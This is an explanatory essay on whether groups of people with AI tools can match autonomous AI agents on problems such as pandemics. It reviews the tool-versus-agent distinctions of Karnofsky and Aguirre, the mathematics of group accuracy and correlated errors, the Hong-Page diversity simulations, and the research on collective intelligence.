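# Can groups of people with AI tools match autonomous AI agents on civilization's hardest problems?

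## The proposal and what it would have to show

Tool AI means AI systems that people use as instruments, in contrast to systems that pursue goals by themselves. Some researchers propose that humanity should not go beyond tool AI, at least for now. Groups of people would still do the science, planning and deciding, with far better software, and nobody would build a machine able to do all of it alone. Supporters argue that tools are safer, and that people using them could get most of what autonomous AI has to offer, even on civilizational problems. These are problems, such as pandemics and climate change, that affect whole societies and take knowledge, discovery, agreement and execution to solve.

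The second half is a claim about performance, so evidence can count for or against it. It compares a collective with a machine that works alone. A collective here means a group of people working on one problem, from a team of three to an institution or an online crowd.

### What the machine may do, and what people keep

The usual distinction between AI tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One objection was that the charity assumed such an AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, pick another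 route or ignore the screen, whereas an agent would choose the route and drive the car.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, describing A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also scored well. A tool also treats D as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, the tool reports that and suggests how to collect it, whereas an agent might collect the data itself. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software of the time worked as a tool, or could easily be made to, and saw no reason why a very intelligent general system should be different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, disagreed. He replied that tool AI would be hard to specify and make safe in much the same ways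 as agent AI, according to *Tool AI*, an entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong.

A tool in Karnofsky's sense can be as general and intelligent as anyone can make it, as long as a person takes the last step.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, draws the line elsewhere, using three properties of AI systems: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that the danger is greatest when all three are high, because that combination makes people so effective and would allow a machine to replace them outright. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general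 nor very capable. A small language model is general, but not very autonomous or intelligent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is highly intelligent, but only at that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them under careful management. Aguirre would prevent systems with all three, chiefly through limits on computing power, stricter liability and regulation by level of risk.

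The two rules classify some systems differently. A highly intelligent, general system that only answers questions easily counts as a tool under Karnofsky's test, but its intelligence and generality are two of the three properties Aguirre considers dangerous. A narrow trading bot that buys and sells without asking anyone is clearly an agent by Karnofsky's test. Aguirre would largely accept it, since he includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among his examples of Tool AI.

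Aguirre claims that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to exploit the systems they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that predict scientific results or recognize speech, are narrow anyway. The world also has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and Aguirre would rather give them powerful instruments than build a machine to replace them. These are reasons to expect good results, but the essay doesn't measure how large the results would be. Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and writes that "this is a real cost."

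Aguirre defines full artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that could perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre points out that no single person can do that, though a large collection of top experts could if someone could combine them. By this standard, a big enough group of experts already has the raw ability, but it is uncertain how much of it remains when real people have to pool what they know, with their meetings, rivalries and misunderstandings.

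Other versions of the proposal emphasize the pooling more than the software. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticize the leading AI laboratories for measuring progress against human performance, prizing independence from human input, and leaving enormous sums in the hands of a few engineers. They want technology that complements people, involves them in setting goals, and lets many different approaches build on one another. Their argument draws on a view of intelligence as social, in which people solve problems through language, shared memory and institutions. They cite research on cultural evolution which found that anatomically modern humans progressed very slowly without institutions of collective communication and memory.

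They also argue from computation that most goals worth having are too complex for any one system to optimize, so a system that can reach useful computing capacity outside itself will usually do better by communicating than by working alone. This seems right, but the argument doesn't require the outside capacity to be human. It applies equally well to a large team of AI agents that exchange messages.

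Their examples include Wikipedia, Taiwan's digital democracy project and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They praise AlphaFold for taking on a job that medical researchers needed done and that computers already did better than people, though its developer, DeepMind, is one of the laboratories whose mission they attack. All three are real achievements that supporters of tools can fairly cite, but none is a comparison with an autonomous system on the same job.

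The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, turned the idea into a scenario in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with experts. It explores what would happen if developers scaled up systems that assist people and have little agency of their own. A companion scenario describes decentralized, democratic and defensive development ("d/acc"). Both run to 2035, and Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for critique, not predictions. In the Future of Life Institute interview *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*, Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed and described tool AI as a path that puts human oversight and democratic control first.

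These sources share contributors as well as ideas, so their agreement is weaker support for the proposal than agreement between independent sources would be. Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI scenario, and Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, contributed to its companion. Aguirre was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control in May 2026, in Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*.

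### One vaccine campaign, run three ways

Writers use "tool" in such different ways that it helps to define some terms. Suppose a health ministry has eight weeks to vaccinate two million children against measles.

A narrow tool is software that does one kind of task when asked. The ministry's planner could give a routing program the list of clinics, the number of refrigerated trucks and the driving times, and get back a delivery schedule. People do everything else. They decide how many doses to order, what to tell parents and whom to hire, and they have to notice if the schedule sends a truck over a flooded bridge.

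An AI assistant is a general model that answers or drafts on request while a person chooses every step. The planner might ask it for a draft budget, then for a list of concerns parents in one district are likely to raise, then for a radio script in three languages. It can help with nearly every part of the campaign, but it does nothing between requests.

An autonomous agent takes a goal, then chooses and carries out many steps without a person approving each one. The ministry would tell it to reach 95 percent of the children in eight weeks within the budget, and give it access to the ordering system and the email accounts. The agent would check stocks, order doses, book trucks and write to the clinics. If it found in week three that one province was behind, it would move nurses there. The minister might learn of this from a weekly summary.

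Many cases fall between assistant and agent, such as an agent that has to ask before it spends more than $10,000. The same model can even be both. As Aguirre notes, developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in other software, so the difference lies largely in what that software lets the model do. This is one reason to doubt that assistants and agents could be kept separate. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to turn into agents.

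To interpret an experiment on people with AI, the reader needs to know whether they had narrow tools or a general assistant. Most recent experiments gave them an assistant, usually a chatbot. Aguirre treats "AI assistant" as another term for Tool AI, so these experiments do bear on the proposal, but they provide little evidence about what a group could do with only a proof checker, a protein-structure predictor and a program that combines forecasts. They also rely on models that are already general and quite intelligent, and that in Aguirre's terms lack only autonomy. Someone who hopes to avoid building very capable general models therefore cannot simply count the results in favor of narrow tools.

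### Four parts of a civilizational problem

Nobody has run an experiment that compares people using AI tools with autonomous agents on a whole civilizational problem, and it is hard to see how anyone could. It would require, for example, two similar societies facing the same epidemic, one with tools and the other with agents. The existing evidence concerns parts of such problems, mostly four of them.

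The first ability is foreseeing what will happen. In a pandemic, that means estimating how fast the disease will spread and how closing schools would affect the spread. Forecasting tournaments test this ability directly, because forecasts are eventually checked against what happened.

Then someone has to discover a solution, such as a vaccine or a cheaper way to store electricity. The best evidence on this step comes from open research problems, where one can compare what groups and autonomous systems have solved and how long each took.

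People must also agree on what to do. Once there is a vaccine, they still have to decide who should get it first, and once batteries are cheaper, who should pay for the power lines. Trials of structured deliberation, in which people discuss an issue under set rules and with balanced information, are relevant to how people reach such agreement.

The last part is to carry out the decision by making the doses, training the nurses and reaching the villages. Experiments are of little use here, and most of the evidence comes from histories of large public efforts.

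In practice the parts affect each other. A forecast can change what people will agree to, and a failed delivery can send researchers back to look for a vaccine that needs no refrigeration. Success on each part separately would therefore not prove success on the whole. But dividing the problem does keep a strong result on one part from being mistaken for success on all four. A system that is very good at discovering drugs, for example, may do nothing for a country that cannot agree on who should receive them.

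### What would count as a match

Suppose forty epidemiologists with good tools need three weeks to write a plan for an outbreak, and an autonomous agent writes an equally good one in an afternoon. If "match" means equal quality, the group has matched the agent.

If "match" means equal quality in equal time, the group has failed badly. Cases double every week, so there are eight times as many by the time its plan is ready three weeks later. "Match" could also mean equal quality at equal cost. Forty people working forty-hour weeks for three weeks put in 4,800 hours, and the agent's computing bill would have to be very large to equal their pay. Cost hardly matters in a pandemic, when almost any sum is worth spending. It matters more for problems that never attract enough money, where it can determine whether anyone works on them.

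Aguirre's claim fits the first meaning best, given the admission that cures would come later. The defense of the delay is that a mistake made in haste could be irreversible, whereas if people wait, they can still build AGI once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. The exceptions are people who would die in the meantime of diseases that a faster path might have cured. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how long it lasts and how dangerous the agents are.

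Two further terms separate results that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than the same people without it. Synergy means that a combination does better than its best part working alone. Suppose there are 100 reports of unusual illness, some of them the start of a real outbreak. Doctors alone classify 60 correctly, an AI system alone classifies 80, and the doctors with the AI system classify 72. This is augmentation, because the doctors classify 12 more reports correctly with the AI system than without it, but it is not synergy, because the AI system does better alone. If they had classified 85 correctly together, there would have been synergy too.

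An experiment that omits the score of 80 for AI alone leaves out the comparison that matters, and the rise from 60 for people alone to 72 for people with AI can then look like good news for the proposal. Even a score of 85 for people with AI might not be enough. The AI system in such an experiment is often an assistant that answers once, while a real competitor could be an agent that looks up hospital records, checks its own work and scores 90. Problems that require agreement are a special case because there may be no score for AI alone: an agent can draft a treaty, but governments have to consent to it.

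## Theory: when a group should beat its members

A group can be right more often than any of its members. The best-known result showing this is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a vote between two answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake is no clue to whether anyone else is mistaken. The theorem shows that a larger group is then more reliable than a smaller one. If 11 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 percent, and it approaches 100 as the group grows. But if voters are wrong more often than right, the majority does worse than its members. If each of the 11 is right only 40 percent of the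 time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out, they may still have heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Suppose the witnesses are honest in 80 percent of a court's cases, and each juror gets 70 percent of those cases right. In the other 20 percent, a convincing witness lies, and each juror gets only 20 percent of those cases right. Each juror is right 60 percent of the time overall. But a very large jury would be right in nearly all the honest cases and wrong in nearly all the others, so its accuracy would level off at 80 percent. For this kind of reason, the entry rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible and prefers the weaker claim that larger groups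 tend to do better.

Many questions call for a number instead of a vote. For these, the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, defined as the estimates' average squared distance from the group's average. This identity is often called the Diversity Prediction Theorem and is associated with Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan.

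Suppose three people estimate how many hospital beds a town will need. They say 40, 50 and 66, and the true number is 50. Their average is 52, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, which average 118.67. Their squared differences from 52 are 144, 4 and 196, which average 114.67. Subtracting gives the group's squared error, 118.67 − 114.67 = 4. The identity holds for any set of numbers, because each person's error is the group's error plus that person's difference from the group average, and those differences sum to zero.

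It follows that the squared error of the group's average can never be larger than the average squared error of its members. But the group can easily do worse than its best member. Here, the person who said 50 beat the group. So the identity doesn't guarantee synergy, which requires the group to beat its best member. More diversity doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate, either. If the third person had said 90 instead of 66, diversity would have risen from 114.67 to 466.67, but the group's squared error would have risen from 4 to 100. Romaniega (2023) similarly complains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity and that Page's case for diversity overlooks this.

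### Why shared mistakes cap the gain

Suppose n judges make errors that average out to zero over many questions, with variance s² (the average squared size of an error). Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With ten judges and r = 0.5, the variance is 0.55s², close to the 0.5s² that two independent judges would achieve. Even a million judges with the same correlation would not reduce it below 0.5s².

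People can create this correlation by all consulting the same AI model. Suppose ten people make independent errors with a typical size of 10, so their average has a typical error of about 3.2. Each then moves halfway toward the answer of one AI assistant, whose errors are also typically 10 and unrelated to theirs. Each person's typical error falls from 10 to about 7, but the error of the group's average rises from 3.2 to about 5.2, because everyone now shares half of the assistant's error. In this example, the assistant's typical error would have to be below about 5.5 for the group to gain. If the group instead collected the ten estimates before anyone consulted the assistant, then averaged in its answer as an eleventh estimate, the typical error would be about 3.0.

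Using models from different AI companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved on Metaculus, the forecasting website Aguirre co-founded. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of such models. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions where this seemed likely.

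For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is shaky because Spiro did not measure the human figure on the same questions. Errors can also correlate because some events are hard to predict. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will make the same error on every toss, however independently they think. Jo (2026) similarly cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can look more dependent than they are when they succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones.

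Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had adopted the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before the launch with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved toward the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. This is weak evidence that forecasters are safe from the models' biases, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, the later forecasts came from the first months of public use, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

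A third test compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated and underestimated in much the same areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87), but afterward the resemblance disappeared. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. With only five topics, the change could easily be due to chance. But if Spiro is right, an AI assistant may share the biases of the person who uses it to check a hunch.

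The cap applies to teams of machines too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one language model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. It found that a prediction market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of the same model did no better by deliberating than by pooling their separate estimates. For judgments of this kind, thousands of copies of an agent may add less than a handful of people who think differently from one another.

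Human users face the same diminishing returns. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) offered 348 participants advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain.

### Diverse solvers against able ones

Averaging helps little in finding a vaccine, because the average of two bad designs is usually another bad design. People solving a problem can instead improve on each other's solutions. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that tools can therefore achieve more in combination than separately.

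The best-known support for this view is a computer simulation by Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

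In Hong and Page's simulation, ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.53, while the ten best individual solvers reached 92.56. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability." But in one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random gave up very little individual ability. The simulation doesn't show that diverse solvers could beat a machine far better than any of them.

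Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a randomly drawn group will outperform a group of the best solvers from a larger pool, provided the groups and the pool are large enough. The theorem assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that any solution short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

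In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the theorem trivial and the simulation contrived. The theorem is false as stated, because if two solutions are equally good, solvers can move between them without making progress. It holds if no two solutions have the same value, but Thompson argued that it then has almost no content. Her example uses a die, with each face standing for one of six kinds of solver. If you throw it fifty times to draw fifty solvers, the group will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best solution. If you instead throw it 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The first group unsurprisingly does better, but the comparison doesn't fit hiring, because an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant.

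Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups with maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. Thompson took this as evidence that randomness, which often improves algorithms, had produced Hong and Page's result.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarizes two replies to Thompson. Page showed that the problem with ties is easy to fix, and Kuehn argued that Thompson's other points do little damage to how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also ran the simulation, and random groups won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. They rejected Thompson's explanation because groups designed to cover as many different step sizes as possible did better than random ones. Under Hong and Page's measure, the same three steps in a different order counted as diverse, so maximizing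 it didn't ensure a wide range of steps.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's circle, the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next, so a solver who does best on one circle owes it more to luck than expertise and has no advantage on another. When Grim and colleagues made neighboring points more alike, the same solvers began to do well on many problems, and groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when solvers could draw on a wider range of step sizes.

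Critics have continued to attack the models. Romaniega argues that the theorem requires someone more able wherever the others fail, and that ability wins under more realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after a replication, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when. That seems fair, but the simulation does show that the best team may not be made up of the best individuals. It also suggests that tools could help a group if they give members new methods to try, rather than giving everyone the same one.

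The kind of task probably matters too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research finding that diversity tends to matter more for estimating quantities, and ability for solving hard technical or mathematical problems. If so, groups should compete more easily with a strong machine at forecasting than at discovery.

### What groups lose by working together

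Hong and Page's solvers pass on their results perfectly and never argue about which solution is better. Real groups achieve less than their members could together, a shortfall the psychologist Ivan Steiner called process loss in 1972. People wait for one another, misunderstand instructions, or make less effort because they expect someone else to do the work. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), explains that each new member therefore tends to add less, and that a group can become too large.

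One reason is the number of communication links. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 10 pairs for five people, 45 for ten and 780 for the forty epidemiologists in the earlier example. If the forty split into five teams of eight, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 150 links. But anything one team learns then has to pass through two leaders before the rest of another team hears of it.

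Suppose each person in a group contributes one unit of work, everyone talks to everyone, and each link between two people uses up a fiftieth of a unit. A group of 50 then produces 25.5 units, but a group of 100 produces only 1, because its 4,950 links use up the other 99. If better software halved the work each link uses up, the group of 100 would produce 50.5 units. The numbers are invented, and no sensible organization would have everyone talk to everyone, but the example shows that a tool could help a large group a great deal without making any member smarter.

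More communication can also damage judgment. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw one another's estimates moved closer together, became more confident and made larger errors as a group. They also report that densely connected groups do well on easy problems, where a good answer spreads quickly, while loosely connected groups do better on hard ones, where it helps to keep exploring several ideas. In simulations by Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), described in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, more links likewise helped artificial agents coordinate but hurt them when they had to negotiate between conflicting aims. A network that works well for delivering vaccines may therefore work poorly for agreeing on who gets them first.

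Groups also need a way to recognize a good answer. *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups may do worse on complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate, even before anyone has to coordinate. A proof checker can verify a proof, but nothing comparable exists for a plan to reform a health system.

### Adding a weaker person to a stronger machine

People can improve on the estimates of a machine that is better than any of them if their errors differ enough from the machine's. Let the machine's typical error be m and a person's larger typical error be h, and assume that neither is biased and that their errors have correlation r. The best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if r is less than m/h. A person whose typical error is twice the machine's can therefore help if the correlation is below 0.5.

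The weights matter as well. Suppose the machine's typical error is 10, the person's is 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. The best combination gives the person one seventh of the weight and lowers the error to about 9.6. Equal weights raise it to about 12, which is worse than the machine alone. A committee that gives the machine one vote among many could easily give it too little weight.

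These calculations require knowing the error sizes and the correlation, which takes a record of past cases that a new disease doesn't have. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a second source is guaranteed to help even when its exact accuracy is unknown. They studied a person deciding whether to use an AI's predictions, but their basic model treats the two sources alike, so it also covers adding a person's predictions to an AI's.

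If the two sources' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, then for combining them to help, it is enough to know that the second source has some minimum covariance with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance must be smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the first source's variance that is noise. As a machine improves, that share shrinks toward zero, and so does the largest error covariance at which a human partner can still help.

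Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and AI errors in data from forecasting and social science. Asking the AI to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently eliminate them. People are most likely to help when they have information the AI lacks, like a nurse who has seen that a bridge is flooded. Controlled trials, discussed later, measure how often human-AI combinations outperform the better of the two working alone.

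### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organized so well that together they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way humans are smarter than other animals.

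A larger and better-equipped group of people comes closest to the collective form of superintelligence. Bostrom thought this form would be strongest on problems that divide into parts which people can work on in parallel and check separately, such as testing a thousand candidate drugs. Autonomous agents can also work in large numbers, so any advantage for people would have to come from differences between members that copies of one model lack.

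Groups can work faster than individuals, but only where the work can be divided. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, forty people can finish it about eight times as fast as one person, and adding more people can never make it more than ten times as fast. AI tools can shorten the individual steps, until the time people need to read and approve the results becomes the limit.

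Quality is the hardest of the three for a group to supply. A narrow tool can give a group's members an ability none of them has, as a protein-structure predictor does for biologists, but someone still has to decide which structure to predict and how to use the result. Hong and Page's theorem assumes that whenever the group is stuck, some member can find a way forward. If a problem needs an idea that no human would have, adding people will not make that assumption true.

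## Laboratory experiments: can a group's ability be measured and raised?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups show the same pattern. If they do, a health ministry could use a few hours of testing to decide which of several teams to trust with a new problem. Researchers could also check whether software makes a team better in general or only at one exercise.

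### Testing a group as if it were a person

In the first of two studies, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text together. The researchers analyzed the scores with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores and the next for only 18 percent. The researchers named the first the collective intelligence factor, or c.

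Finally, each group played checkers against a computer to test whether c predicted performance on a new task. A group's c score had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played. The correlation for its members' average intelligence was only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. But with 40 groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of members' intelligence.

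The 43 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because even five unrelated tasks would give 20 percent. If every pair of five tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance. The average correlation in this study was 0.28, for which the formula gives 42 percent. So the groups that did well on one task did somewhat better on the others, with many exceptions. Tests of individual intelligence produce first factors of about the same size, 30 to 50 percent.

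The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks, bringing the total across both studies to 699 participants. The first factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance in scores. This time the new task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict building rules. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated at 0.33 with performance. Among groups, members' average intelligence correlated at 0.18 with performance, and c was the better predictor. The difference between the two correlations could be chance in samples of this size, so it doesn't establish that intelligence matters less in groups.

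Woolley and colleagues found that three things predicted c, while group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. Groups scored higher if their members were better at naming the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes, a test of what the researchers call social sensitivity (a correlation of 0.26). Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded speech, c was lower if a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns). Groups with a larger share of women also scored higher (a correlation of 0.23), mostly because women did better on the eyes test. These correlations don't show that evening out the conversation would make a group smarter, since people may speak up more in groups that are already doing well. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* adds that many people score near the top of the eyes test,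 so it may not distinguish between them well.

### How much comes from the members

In 2017, the psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported a much simpler explanation, that smart groups are groups of smart people. *High-performing teams* quotes their finding that members' average IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences." If that is right, c mostly measures individual intelligence. Their choice of tasks may have contributed to this result, because several, such as filling in missing letters and completing visual patterns, closely resemble ordinary IQ tests. Social skill might matter more in tasks that involve more negotiation.

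Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, criticized the statistics instead. They reanalyzed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some of the correlation between tasks was artificial. A few groups that hardly try will score badly on everything, which alone makes the tasks look related. The same can happen when the data are nested, meaning the groups fall into clusters that differ from one another.

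Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data did not support the claim of artifacts. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

Two larger analyses in 2021 reached different conclusions about how far to trust c. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley and Malone, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor that predicts performance on new tasks. How a group collaborated was the strongest predictor of c, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition.

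Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), who wrote *g versus c*, had no such connection. They found that c had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, which means it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. All but one of the studies behind this figure came from Woolley and colleagues. Members' average IQ had a correlation of just 0.06 with performance in the five samples that measured it, but three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which covered many more kinds of research, had put that correlation at 0.28. By that figure, average IQ predicts a group's performance about as well as c does.

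Rowe and colleagues also noticed that every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Some of these failures are matters of interpretation. Bates and Gupta, for example, found a strong first factor and disputed only its source. Others are more damaging. One independent team tested 86 online groups and concluded, in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017), that the factor need not appear at all. Their first factor accounted for 42 percent of the variation, almost exactly Woolley's figure, even though only half the correlations between tasks were positive. With so few tasks, a large first factor is very weak evidence of a general group ability.

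The evidence still supports a modest claim, that groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others. Across the 12 samples for which Rowe and colleagues had the data, 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks were positive. The tendency was strongest among tasks that resemble IQ tests and weakest among more open-ended ones, such as thinking of ways to bring tourists to a town. Planning for a pandemic is more like the open-ended tasks. The stronger claim made in 2010, that members' own intelligence hardly matters, now looks doubtful.

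Even the defenders have moved toward a more complicated model. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalyzed the same 22 studies and found that a model with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted better than the alternatives. It fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had learned over time how to work together. Most groups in this literature don't get that time, because they have two to six members who spend only an hour or two on a battery of tests, usually in a laboratory. Exceptions include student project teams and video-game teams that researchers followed for six months. But a national outbreak team may work together for years, with ranks, budgets and old quarrels that laboratory groups don't have.

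### When a group beats its best member

A group with a high c score does better than other groups, but it may not do better than its ablest member would have done alone, which is what synergy requires. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether groups achieve synergy and whether that depends on the task's complexity.

Their participants assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and participants tried to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as "Students A and J may not share a room or be in adjacent rooms." A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. In a second phase, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals each solved five new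 problems, with up to ten minutes per problem. Group members could send each other text messages and move different students at the same time.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers drew sets of three people who had worked separately and compared the group with one member of each set. They chose that member at random or by who had scored highest, worked fastest or been most efficient in the first phase. Managers face a similar choice, since they know who did well last time but not who will do best today.

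Groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen person, by about 0.13 standard deviations, but worse ones than the person with the best past score, by about 0.08, regardless of the problem's complexity. Groups had no advantage in speed on simple problems, but on the most complex ones they finished as quickly as the fastest individual and were more efficient than the most efficient individual. Scores fell as the problems became harder, but University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* explains that the groups' gain in speed more than made up for it.

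"Efficient" here means a high score per minute of elapsed time. A group of three that finishes in the same time as one person uses three times as much labor. A ministry with three planners and three separate problems might therefore do better by assigning one problem to each planner.

The room problems also had known best answers. The researchers ranked them by how long a computer program needed to find the optimum, so a narrow tool could have beaten every group in the experiment. Researchers use such problems because they are easy to score, but the results show little about how groups handle an unanswered question. The problems are also not very taxing. In *Better together*, a 2026 study, participants who assigned nine students to six rooms under eight rules rated their mental effort at only about 5 out of 9.

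Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, used the same 196 groups to study why some performed better than others. Members' average skill had more than twice the effect of skill diversity on a group's score, and three times the effect of social perceptiveness, which they measured with the same eyes test. Skill was also nearly 12 times as important as social perceptiveness for predicting the scores of groups not used to fit the model. Having members with different problem-solving styles made no detectable difference, so the results did not support the theory that diverse solvers beat able ones.

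Skill had an advantage as a predictor because the researchers had measured it on the same kind of room problem. A government facing a new disease can rarely check how people did on a similar one. The finding does not really contradict Riedl's, in which collaboration ranked first. A manager could use both measures, testing people's skill to choose the members and then watching how they collaborate once they are at work. Even the best of 100 statistical models predicted only 45 percent of the variation in the groups' scores.

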